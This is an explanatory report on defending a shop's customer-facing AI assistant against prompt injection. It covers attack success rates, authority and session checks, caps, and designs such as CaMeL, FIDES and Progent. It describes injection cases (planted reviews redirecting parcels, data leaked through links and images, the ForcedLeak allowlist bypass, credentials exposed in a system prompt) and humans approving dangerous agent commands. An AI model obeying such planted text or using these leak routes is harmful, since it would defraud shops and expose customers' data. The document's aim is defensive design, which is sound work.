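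One explanation for the gap is that some targets are much weaker than others. If each attempt had a 7.5 per cent chance of success against 63 per cent of the targets and no chance against the rest, the success rates would be 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 34 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Attackers would breach the weak targets early and gain nothing from further attempts on the strong ones. Other mixtures would fit the three figures about as well, including some in which the strong targets are breached after a few thousand attempts.

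Another explanation is that the attempts resemble one another. An attacker who has failed fifty times with similar texts will probably fail with the next similar one, but a more inventive attacker might succeed. Testing can identify the safe targets if the targets themselves differ, but if the attacks were too alike, a target that survived the test may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

The Shade results at least partly support the second explanation. With the probes on, the earlier attacker succeeded in 2.05 per cent of attempts. If its successes had been spread evenly across scenarios, it would have breached about 98 per cent of them within 200 attempts, but it breached only 45 per cent. The stronger attacker then breached all but four scenarios, so most of the 22 that had looked safe were safe only from the earlier attacker.

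An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, a 1 per cent chance of success on each message would have given about 14 per cent over fifteen rounds, but the highest measured rate was 19 per cent. The attackers probably learned something from the refusals.

### Do lower rates prevent harm?

Developers argue that better resistance to injection matters in practice. When Anthropic released Opus 5, its employee Boris Cherny wrote that the model's resistance to injection excited him more than any of its other scores (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls the Shade tests deliberately permissive. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking well enough to practise on it, and that each further attempt makes detection more likely.

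Lower success rates force an attacker to make more attempts. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1 divided by *p*, the success rate per attempt. At 4.7 per cent, that is about 21 attempts. In Gray Swan's test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07 per cent, which means about 1,400 attempts. The two rates come from different collections of attacks, so they don't measure one model's progress over another, but a difference of that size would deter anyone seeking a small gain, such as a free pair of shoes.

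The benefit is greatest against planted text. At a success rate of 0.07 per cent, the shoe shop's hostile review would divert about one parcel every three days instead of five a day. Most of the injections that surveys have found on the open web are crude templates, and a model that ignores them protects customers who would not have known they were at risk.

A service open to the public has no natural limit on attempts. After a refusal, a customer can start a new conversation, and the model has no record of the refusal unless the deployer keeps track of her. Jain and colleagues tested this situation. She can also use software to write and send the messages. At a success rate of 0.07 per cent per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Attackers can also learn methods from each other. The method used against Instagram accounts, for example,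 spread on Telegram.

Anthropic's point about detection holds only if the deployer monitors the assistant and acts on what it finds. Its point about practice is weaker for customer service than for most uses, because anyone can talk to the deployed system.

Which side is right depends on the kind of loss. Some losses are small and add up, such as rude replies and undeserved vouchers. Halving the attack success rate roughly halves these, and a deployer can accept what remains. Others take only one successful attack, such as the takeover of a well-known person's account or the copying of a customer database. For these, a lower success rate delays the loss, but the first attack that works still gives the attacker everything. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues).

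Narisetty and colleagues similarly argue that training and filters cannot guarantee protection, though they do not claim that these defences always fail. They conclude that the defences reduce the number of incidents without setting a limit on it. The evidence supports that position. Training and filters are still worth including despite the results from Nasr and colleagues, because the crude attacks that these defences stop are also the most common.

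A deployer can get more from filters by making them stricter on some channels than on others. If a classifier rejects a harmless review, the assistant can summarise the rest and the customer loses almost nothing, but if it wrongly rejects her own message, she may lose her refund. It therefore makes sense to filter reviews, web pages and delivery notes aggressively, but to ask a customer who sends a suspicious message to rephrase it, or to pass her to a member of staff. The deployer should also test any classifier on a sample of its own past conversations before buying it, because vendors' collections of harmless text may contain few angry messages, pasted invoices or messages in two languages.

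A good score is most dangerous when people use it to justify giving the assistant more access. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse the refund tool makes improper refunds rarer, but it doesn't limit how large they can be.

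## What may the assistant be allowed to do if an attacker might control it?

The largest refund an attacker can get is the largest the refund tool will pay, however good the filters in front of it are. David C therefore advises designers to focus on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the assistant can do. Designers can set those limits using his worst-case test, which assumes that an attacker operates each tool directly. If the company could not accept the worst result, it should narrow the tool's permissions or not give the assistant that tool.

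In the shoe shop, an attacker who controlled the original address tool could redirect every parcel still in the warehouse. If the tool worked only on the logged-in customer's orders, the attacker could redirect only her parcels. If she also had to confirm each new address on a form that the model cannot fill in or submit, the attacker could not redirect them without her confirmation. After each restriction, the deployer can reassess what an attacker could still do, and add more restrictions until the worst outcome is tolerable.

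OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar position by comparing the assistant to a human support worker. A company expects some customers to lie to its support workers, so it gives the workers rules and limits the refunds their software will issue. OpenAI recommends asking what controls should apply to a human in the same job, and applying them to the assistant. This is a sensible minimum, but assistants operate at a larger scale than support workers, which is a reason for tighter limits.

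### No more authority than the people it reads

David C also cites a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than a given party while it is processing that party's text. A model that reads email from strangers should therefore have no tools that the company would refuse to give a stranger.

When the context contains text from several people, the assistant keeps only the permissions they all share. If *P*₁ is the set of things the first author may do, *P*₂ the set for the second author, and so on, the assistant may do

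*A* = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

The system prompt doesn't narrow the set of actions the assistant may take, because the deployer may do everything. A customer's message narrows it to what she may do, such as changing the address on her own orders. If a stranger's review then enters the context, almost no actions remain, because neither the customer nor the reviewer has rights over the other's orders. The assistant can still look up prices and sizes, but it can no longer redirect the customer's parcel, whatever the review contains.

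Computer scientists worked on the same problem in the 1970s. Ken Biba's integrity models give every program and every piece of data a level of trustworthiness, and Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, lists three policies that Biba built on those levels. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but each reading can lower its level:

new level of the program = min(old level, level of the data)

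The program cannot then alter anything above its new level. Biba allowed levels that could not be ranked against each other, and for two such levels he used the highest level below both. If the levels are sets of permissions, that level is the intersection of the two sets, so the rule for assistants is a low-water mark policy.

Biba's strict integrity policy forbids a program from reading less trusted data. According to Young, people usually mean this version when they say "the Biba model", and it is the only one that had much lasting influence. A shop can't use it for an assistant whose job is to read customers' messages. The remaining policy, the ring policy, lets a program read anything and keep its level, but the program must check for itself that bad data doesn't corrupt its work. Many assistants today in effect run on the ring policy, although a language model can't do this checking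 reliably.

Under the low-water mark, a program's level can only fall, so it may lose access to files it still needs, and only a restart can restore that access. An assistant is easy to restart. If a customer reads a summary of reviews and then wants to change her address, the software can open a fresh context that contains the system prompt and her own messages. It should leave out the model's earlier replies, which may repeat text from the reviews. Splitting the work between separate models can avoid the need to restart.

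Taken literally, the intersection is too strict. A reviewer isn't allowed to see a customer's orders, so an assistant that had read a review could not tell the customer when her parcel will arrive. But the reviewer learns nothing if the answer goes only to her, so limits on disclosure should depend on who receives the output. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose that an assistant should use only content that everyone involved in the interaction is allowed to see. If it drafts Alice's reply to Bob, it can use documents that both of them are allowed to read, but it needs Alice's explicit consent to use any others. A workable rule for the shop is to allow an action only if every author of content in the context is permitted to take it, and to disclose information only if every recipient is permitted to see it.

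Both halves depend on the software tracking who wrote each piece of text. It can identify the source of reviews and payment references, which come from their own database fields, but not of text that a customer copied from elsewhere and pasted into the chat, so it treats that text as hers. Stored memories need to be labelled with their origin when they are saved. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), a memory keeps the authority of its origin, and one from an untrusted origin cannot lead to an action until at least two independent parties have vouched for it.

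### One customer, one session

Many companies connect an assistant to their systems through a *service account*, a login that belongs to the software and can usually see every customer's records. The database then has no way to tell one customer's request from another's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the resulting fault exactly. If *R* is the list of permitted accesses, the assistant acts as a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user and

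(user, resource) ∉ *R*, but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

The paper's example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent, unlike her, may read the personnel database.

Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports a month-long test of two assistants that a company's employees used through Slack. The assistants acted through over-privileged service accounts instead of with the requester's own permissions. In threads with several people, an assistant also leaked email and video-meeting data that belonged to other employees.

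The remedy is to run each tool with the customer's own session, the record that the shop's web server creates when she logs in. Suppose the model requests a refund for order 1042. The software takes the customer's identity from the session and searches the database for an order with that number that belongs to her. It returns the same "order not found" whether the order belongs to somebody else or doesn't exist. The refund tool has no field for a customer's name or account, so nothing the model writes can change whose orders the tool reaches.

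Some older systems accept only a service account. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a check that runs before requests reach them. The software identifies the user from the session, checks that this user may act through the service account, and then attaches the account's credentials. An agent working for a user gets the permissions of that user's role and no others. In the shop, this check would establish only that the customer may use the order system, so the software must still restrict each search to her orders.

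The authorisation check has to run on every tool call. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. It looks for those that authorise access once, then reuse the stored result for later requests regardless of who makes them. A reviewer who only confirmed that an authorisation check existed would pass such a server.

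The system must take the user's identity from the login, never from the conversation. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each user's messages carry a cryptographic signature and every tool call must cite the verified message it follows from, so the gateway doesn't rely on the agent software to identify the current user. An ordinary web shop can get much of the same protection by taking the user's identity from the login session, provided the model can't write to that session.

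*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) shows why a check that reads the conversation is weaker. Software often condenses a long conversation into a summary to save space. In the paper's banking example, an authorisation policy derived from the context refused a recipient before the conversation was condensed and accepted the same recipient afterwards, although no component had malfunctioned. The paper also proves that how well a text-only check can detect a forged record is limited by how much the forgery's text differs from that of a genuine record. If the two texts are identical, no improved detector or summary will help, whereas a database lookup is unaffected.

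The session should also determine what the model sees. The software should fetch only that customer's records, and only the fields the task needs, because nobody can make the model reveal data that never entered its context. For an order, these fields might be the status, dates, items and prices. The page can show a courier's free-text note beside the reply, so the customer can read it without it entering the model's context.

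For the same reason, the system prompt should not contain passwords, access keys or unpublished discount codes. Prompt injection is only one way it can leak. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, describe a large company's public assistant whose developers had left a debugging mode on. One malformed web request produced an error page that displayed the system prompt and an administrator's username and password. With these credentials, the researchers could read every conversation and found live login tokens for the company's identity system. A deployer should write the system prompt on the assumption that customers will read it. Credentials belong in the software that runs the tools, and they should grant as little access as possible because that software can leak too.

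### Caps and reversible actions

An authorisation check can confirm that an order belongs to the customer, but not that what she says about it is true. Sometimes another record can confirm her claim. For example, if she says she has returned a pair of shoes, the refund tool can wait until the warehouse has scanned the parcel. But there may be no such record when a customer reports that a parcel never arrived, so the shop has to limit what it pays on her word alone.

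Suppose an attacker controls *a* accounts with suitable orders, each account can get *k* such refunds of at most *c* pounds, the shop pays at most *G* pounds a day in such refunds altogether, and it takes *d* days to notice the abuse. The loss is then at most

min(*a* × *k* × *c*, *d* × *G*)

If each account can receive one refund of up to £100, an attacker with 50 accounts can take £5,000. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker could take £100,000 without a daily limit. Limiting total refunds to £500 a day caps the loss at £22,000 if the shop takes 44 days to notice, as Meta's dates imply it did with the Instagram abuse. The shop may find that too much, but it can choose a lower limit, whereas it cannot choose an attack success rate.

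An attacker can use up a shop-wide limit early in the day, so claims above the limit should go to staff rather than be refused. The deployer also has to cap the right quantity. The hostile review in the original design caused one address change per customer, so a cap on changes per customer would never have been reached. The attack would have reached a shop-wide limit on address changes, and it would have triggered an alert for several customers' orders going to the same new address.

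Caps work better when the shop can undo what the assistant did. The shop can correct an address until the parcel leaves the warehouse, so it might hold changed orders for a few hours and send the customer a notice with a link to cancel. The notice must go to contact details on file before the conversation. Store credit is easier to take back than a bank transfer. The shop can't take back a disclosed record or a sent email, so it needs to check those actions beforehand.

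### Links, images and outgoing messages

An assistant that cannot send email can still leak data through its replies. A link's address can contain private text, which the linked site's owner receives when the customer clicks. An image's address can leak text in the same way, and the customer's browser may load the image without a click. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the possible ways to leak data "almost limitless" and observes that vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking the particular route used.

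A shop can severely restrict its assistant, because the assistant rarely needs to contact the outside world. The shop's software can display replies as plain text, with no outside images, and build any links itself from product and order numbers. It can limit email to the address on the customer's account. It can also remove phone numbers and email addresses other than the shop's own, which would stop some fake requests to "contact support".

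General-purpose products need more freedom, and Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* shows how restrictions on them have failed. In the ForcedLeak case, Salesforce's list of permitted sites still included a domain whose registration had expired, and the researchers registered it. Anthropic restricted a web-reading tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but the tool also accepted links on pages it had already opened. Before Anthropic removed that exception, a researcher used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to its own user, but those messages could load outside images when the user opened them.

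OpenAI has two controls of this kind. Safe Url is designed to detect when an assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval. Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests but does not try to keep injections out. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, recommends it for people at elevated risk, because it disables some functions. A shop's assistant would have little need for those functions, so there is a good case for making such limits the default there.

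### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An assistant is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The Salesforce agent that read a stranger's sales form had all three. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft, and Willison considers the ability to communicate the easiest to remove.

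The trifecta covers only theft of data. An improper refund or a redirected parcel can happen without any private data leaving the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third condition. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
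- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as an order. An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh context requires human approval or another reliable form of validation. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available. He soon added that Meta's diagram wrongly marks the combination of [A] and [C] as safe. For example, a shop's assistant with no access to customer records could still do damage if it could reserve stock, because an attacker could make it reserve every pair of shoes and so take them off sale.

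The rule is also hard to apply to a public assistant. Property [A] is present from the customer's first message, and a refund needs both [B] and [C], so an assistant that issues refunds has all three. Meta's example is a public travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private information. It stays within the rule by asking a human to confirm every booking or payment and by opening only web addresses from trusted sources. If that human is the traveller, the confirmation protects her from a hostile web page but doesn't protect the travel company from an attack by her.

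Another weakness is that the rule counts each property as either present or absent. An assistant that can see one customer's orders and one that can search the whole database both have property [B], although the possible losses are very different. Meta acknowledges part of this by calling the rule a supplement to *least privilege*, the principle of giving each part of a system only the access its task needs. Meta also excludes "lower consequence" results such as misinformation in a reply, but in the bunq demonstration a misleading reply was the whole attack. Finally, the rule applies within a session, so deployers have to account for stored memory, which can bring a stranger's text into a new session.

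For a deployer, the trifecta and the Rule of Two are most useful for quickly spotting a dangerous design, but they don't specify which orders the address tool should reach or how large a refund may be. The authority rule gives a more exact answer. A check in code can also count as the "reliable" validation that Meta asks for, so the shop can refund returned shoes after the warehouse scan without human approval.

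### Confirmation by the customer, approval by staff

Confirmation helps when the person confirming knows something the attacker cannot fake and has a reason to object. If a hostile review or a pasted message makes the assistant request an address change, the customer can stop it because she knows whether she is moving. If she is the attacker, she will confirm the request, so confirmation does not protect the shop's money. If someone else is using her account, only a check outside that session helps, such as a code sent to the email address already on file.

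The software has to produce the confirmation, because the model could describe one action and request another. The shop's page should show the order, the old address and the new one as they appear in the actual request, with a button that the model cannot press. It should also show the whole transaction, because software can combine separately approved values in a way that nobody reviewed. For example, a customer who has approved an address for one order and a payment for another has not approved sending the second order to that address. *PerMIT* (2026) proves that a memory system for agents lets only approved values reach sensitive tools, but notes that this guarantee does not cover complete transactions.

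Approval by staff protects the shop when the customer is the attacker, but it adds an independent check only if the employee looks at evidence from elsewhere, such as the courier's tracking record and the account's history of claims. If she sees only the assistant's summary, she gets the attacker's story from the system she is supposed to be checking. Accountants use a similar principle, separation of duties, in which no single person can complete a sensitive transaction. Two approvals based on the same text don't satisfy it. Bhatt and colleagues describe leaks that would get past even a person who carefully reviews every draft.

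People also approve requests they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

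The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and coding differs from customer service. Anthropic was also using the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with the result. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval. People may examine plans more closely because plans come up less often and give them something to judge. Plans may also contain more to disagree with.

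A shop should therefore ask its employees for few approvals and make each one worth reading. Suppose customers request 400 refunds a day and an employee needs two minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take more than 13 hours, so in practice she would approve them without checking. If code settles 380 of them using the warehouse scans and the caps, the other 20 take her 40 minutes. Having a second model review the rest instead, as Anthropic did, would bring back the weaknesses of classifiers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

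### The shop's permissions, before and after

The table applies these controls to the shop's original assistant. The last column again assumes that the attacker fully controls the model.

| Task | Before | After | Worst remaining result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | Any visitor, with all tools available | Any visitor, with public pages only | An embarrassing or false statement in the shop's name |
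| Order lookup | Any order number | The logged-in customer's own orders, without free-text notes | She gets a false account of her own order |
| Address change | Any order, at once | Her own orders before dispatch; she confirms on a form, and a notice goes to her registered email | She confirms without reading, ignores the notice and loses a parcel |
| Refund for returned shoes | Any order; the thirty-day limit is only in the system prompt | Her own orders; code checks the date and the warehouse scan | She returns worn shoes and gets her money back |
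| Refund for a missing parcel | Any order, any amount | Her own orders; £100, once per account in 90 days, £500 a day across the shop; staff decide the rest | The shop loses up to £500 a day to false claims |
| Review summary | In the same context as the order tools | In a fresh context with no order tools or customer records; plain text | The summary is false |
| Help for support staff | Higher refund limit, all orders, email to anyone | The open case only; the employee approves refunds in the order system; email goes only to that customer | An employee approves a false claim or sends the customer a misleading email |
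| Stored memory | Any note, used in later conversations | Shoe size and similar preferences, chosen from fixed options | The assistant recommends the wrong size |

Account recovery isn't in the table because the assistant has no tool for it. It can point a customer to the ordinary recovery page, where code sends the recovery link only to the registered address. Meta's system failed to check that the address it was given matched the registered one.

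The planted review that would have diverted five parcels a day can now produce only a misleading summary, even if it succeeds every time. Customers can still lie about their own parcels, as they could when people answered the messages, but the shop has estimated how much it would lose.

Some of these limits inconvenience honest customers. A visitor who has forgotten her password can't get her order status from the chat, and someone whose £180 boots really went missing has to wait for an employee. Customers also have to repeat themselves when the software starts a fresh context without the assistant's earlier answers. If a limit causes many complaints, the shop can relax it, provided it first reassesses the worst an attacker could do.

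## Which designs keep untrusted text from choosing the actions?

When the shoe shop's assistant summarises reviews in a fresh context with no order tools, a hostile review can spoil the summary but cannot redirect a parcel. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues develop this idea into six designs, based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each design gives up some tasks to make the others safer.

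An assistant with good authorisation checks still needs a design that keeps untrusted text from choosing its actions. If a planted review prompts the assistant to make a request in the customer's own session, that request passes the checks.

### Six patterns

In the *action-selector* pattern, the model only translates a request into an item on a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order. The software carries out the action and shows the customer the result without returning it to the model, so untrusted text in the result, like a courier's note, cannot steer the model. The customer's own message can still make the model pick the wrong action, so the possible damage depends on the most harmful action on the list. The model also can't answer questions about the result, because it never sees it.

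The *plan-then-execute* pattern lets the model see results, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. If an employee asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the model plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss before it reads anything. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry can't add a third call, but they can change the body of the email. Even if a plan contains only commands to find and move files, an injection could still use them to put sensitive files on a public drive.

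The *map-reduce* pattern suits tasks with many documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns an answer in a restricted form, such as a number or a yes or no. Ordinary code, or another model, then combines the answers. The shoe shop could have a separate copy read each review and report whether the shoe runs small, true to size or large, and then count the answers. A hostile review could change only the answer from the copy that read it. In the ObliInjection tests, by contrast, one contaminated passage determined almost every summary. The shop would have to give up the written summary, and someone who posts fifty reviews could still change fifty answers.

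Willison proposed the *dual-model* pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and requests tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, which the privileged model uses without seeing the answer itself. When a tool runs, the software replaces the name with the stored answer. An injection can still take over the quarantined model and change what it returns. If the task is to find an email address in a document and send a message to it, the attacker can choose the address.

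In the *code-then-execute* pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request, and the software runs it. The program can call tools and quarantined models. Third-party content can't add steps to the program, but it can still alter the data the program processes.

In *context minimisation*, the software deletes the customer's message once it has served its purpose. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win her a large discount. The model turns her request into a database search for current offers. The software then deletes her message, and the model writes its reply from the search results. She can still influence the search, but her text is no longer there to influence the price the model quotes.

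### The furniture retailer's chatbot

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to a furniture retailer's chatbot that can answer questions about products and opening hours, file returns, cancel orders and schedule installations. They focus on what customers type, and they think the largest problem is keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture.

Their first design puts a topic classifier in front of the model to refuse any message unrelated to furniture. This rarely hinders honest customers. But one yes or no for a whole message is a coarse test, and if the classifier is itself a language model, an injection can mislead it.

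The second design is an action-selector with a list of requests that customers might make. The software converts the customer's message and each listed request into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how similar they are. If the message is close enough to a listed request, the software carries out that request. An attacker may be able to manipulate the similarity score, but presumably every request on the list is safe. This protection holds only if the software runs the listed request and not the customer's own wording. The drawback is that honest customers can't get help with requests the developers didn't think of.

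The third design adds context minimisation for cases where a model has to summarise or format the result. That model receives a cleaned-up version of the request and the result, but not the customer's message. This helps an honest customer who has pasted in a hostile prompt, because the prompt can no longer make the model put her data into a link.

The second and third designs work well together, since one chooses the action and the other controls the reply. They are safe in this case largely because the chatbot does only what customers could already do on the website, so lying to it gains them nothing extra. The shoe shop's assistant has a harder job because it also pays customers for parcels they report missing, and a website button can't establish whether a report is true.

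### CaMeL: a program with rules about its data

Planning the actions before reading third-party content stops that content from choosing them, but not from supplying their details. In an address change, for example, the attacker only needs to control the new address. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, adds rules based on where each detail came from.

Suppose a customer writes, "Please send my boots to the pickup point the courier suggested." The privileged model sees only this message and writes a program such as:

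```
order = find_order("boots")
note  = read_courier_note(order)
place = extract_address(note)
change_address(order, place)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The third line calls a quarantined model to find the address in the courier's note. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, so the record for `place` lists the note as its source. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks that record against a rule for the address tool.

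The deployer has to write these rules. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) ran tests with its own CaMeL rules, which required arguments such as a recipient or an amount to come from trusted fields. A similar rule in the shop could accept an address only from the customer or her account. The interpreter would then stop and ask her to approve the pickup point. If the note also contained a refund request, it would have no effect, because the program has no line that requests a refund.

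The same protection can extend to several cooperating agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers an injection stored in a database. The injection reaches the agent that searches the database, then the agent that coordinates the work. Both receive it as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as data and doesn't let it influence either agent's sequence of steps.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL does not try to prevent harm that consists only of text. The fake login request at bunq would probably still have reached the customer, because she had asked for a reply. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways private data can leak indirectly, one of them through errors that an attacker causes.

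### FIDES: labels on everything the model reads

CaMeL fixes its program before the model sees any tool output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. In FIDES, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, but the software labels every piece of data and checks the labels before a tool runs.

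One label records integrity, meaning whether the data is trusted, and the other records confidentiality, meaning who may see it. In the more detailed version, the first label is the set of people who could have written the data and the second is the set of people who may read it. When the model combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the labels of the result are

writers = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

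readers = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If a reply draws on an order record that the customer may read and a staff note that she may not, the reply is labelled as staff-only. Under two rules based on these labels, a tool with serious consequences may run only if everything that led to the request is trusted, and data may leave the system only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

On its own, this scheme would soon leave an assistant unable to act, as Biba's low-water mark policy would. After the assistant read one untrusted review, the address tool would stop working. FIDES avoids this by hiding the review from the model. If a result has a worse label than the context, the software stores it under a name and shows the model only the name. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the dual-model pattern for this reason.

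When the model needs to know something about the hidden text before it can choose the next step, it can have a quarantined model answer a question in a restricted form. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which leaves little room for an injection. The deployer can let such a short answer influence an action without letting the text behind it do so. But ten yes-or-no answers together can distinguish 1,024 cases, so the deployer should also limit how many questions the model may ask.

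### Progent: rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls only the model's tool calls and leaves its context unchanged. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example that the recipient of a message must be Alice. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows. Progent is simpler to add to an existing assistant than CaMeL, but it doesn't track where an argument came from.

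A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The agent may later need tools that these rules don't allow. In the paper's example, a user asks it to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list turns out to require a summary of recent emails on Slack, which takes tools that nobody could have foreseen from the request.

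The model that writes the rules can propose such changes, but it may by then have read an injection. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any change that allows a new call needs approval. In tests with a benchmark called AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of changes did.

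*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, and that hostile tool results may lead to looser rules. The approval step addresses the second problem only if the approver can tell a necessary change from a hostile one, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Like CaMeL, Progent does not cover attacks on the text of a reply.

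### Whom the designs trust

Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted, and Shi and colleagues assume that the user is benign. Both assumptions suit a personal assistant better than a shop's customer-facing assistant.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund by falsely claiming that her boots never arrived. CaMeL's privileged model writes a program that requests the refund because she asked for it. Progent's model writes a rule that allows it. FIDES labels her message as trusted and lets the refund tool run. All three systems work as designed, but the shop still loses the money. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that plan-then-execute has the same limitation.

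The assumption can also fail with an honest customer, because the system treats text she pastes into the chat as her own. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES, as deployed, treats unlabelled data as trusted. If a developer added a gift-message field to the order record and forgot to label it, the system would therefore treat whatever strangers wrote there as trusted.

Two of these systems can be adapted to a customer whom the deployer doesn't trust. Progent lets an organisation set fixed rules and applies them before the rules for the task, which can't allow a call that the fixed rules forbid. The shop could use a fixed rule to forbid refunds above £100, whatever the customer writes. But the rules check only the arguments of a single call, so they can't count her refunds over 90 days, and the refund tool should still enforce that limit.

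FIDES lets a deployer label user messages differently. The shop could label a customer's message as written by her and allow an address change only when the set of writers includes nobody but her and the shop. For a refund amount, it could require the shop to be the only writer, so the figure has to come from the order database. These checks would apply the authority rule from the previous section.

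The table shows whom each design protects and where the shoe shop might use it.

| Design | Does it protect the customer from third-party content? | Does it protect the shop from the customer? | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Yes, because the model never reads it | Partly: she can trigger only listed actions | Order status and links to account pages |
| Plan-then-execute | Partly: it can change details but not add actions | No | Emailing her a copy of an invoice |
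| Map-reduce | Partly: each text affects only its own result | No | Counting reviewers' opinions on fit |
| Dual model | Partly: it can change the extracted data | No | Reading an invoice she uploads |
| CaMeL (code-then-execute with data rules) | Yes for actions the rules cover, but not for misleading replies | No | An address taken from a courier's note |
| Context minimisation | Only from text she has pasted in | Partly: her wording can't shape the final reply | Writing replies from order data |
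| FIDES | Yes for actions, if every label is right | Only if the shop stops labelling her messages as trusted | Conversations that mix orders and reviews |
| Progent | Mostly: it blocks calls outside her request | Only through the shop's fixed rules | A ceiling on each refund |

The authorisation checks and caps provide most of the shop's protection from its customers, and no design in the table can replace them. The designs mainly protect customers from strangers. The simple ones are probably enough for that at the shoe shop, since most of its customers want one of perhaps a dozen things. An action-selector for orders and map-reduce for reviews would cover nearly all of these requests, and a small team could build both. CaMeL and FIDES make more sense for an assistant whose tasks nobody can list beforehand.

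### What the systems achieve and what they cost

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking. The table gives the main results, but its rows come from different models and set-ups, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System and source | Model | Attack success, without and with the system | Tasks completed, without and with the system |
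|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, developers' result cited by Narisetty and colleagues | o3 | No success with CaMeL | 84% and 77% |
| CaMeL, run by Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% and 0% | 61.9% and 30.9% |
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 152 successful attacks and none | 84% and 50% |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, replicated by Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% and 4.2% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

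In its best-known result, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks, seven percentage points fewer than an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a deployer who pays by the token would pay nearly three times as much. The small loss in completed tasks also depends on a strong model. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with a cheaper model, and it completed half as many tasks as the undefended agent. They let it retry a failed program three times instead of ten, but CaMeL's developers had themselves reported only about 35 per cent.

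The FIDES percentages are averages over the four settings. Costa and colleagues also applied their rules to an ordinary agent that hides nothing from its model. With those rules, the agent also stopped every attack but completed only 42 per cent of the tasks. The rules therefore provide the security, and hiding data recovers some of the lost usefulness. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered more.

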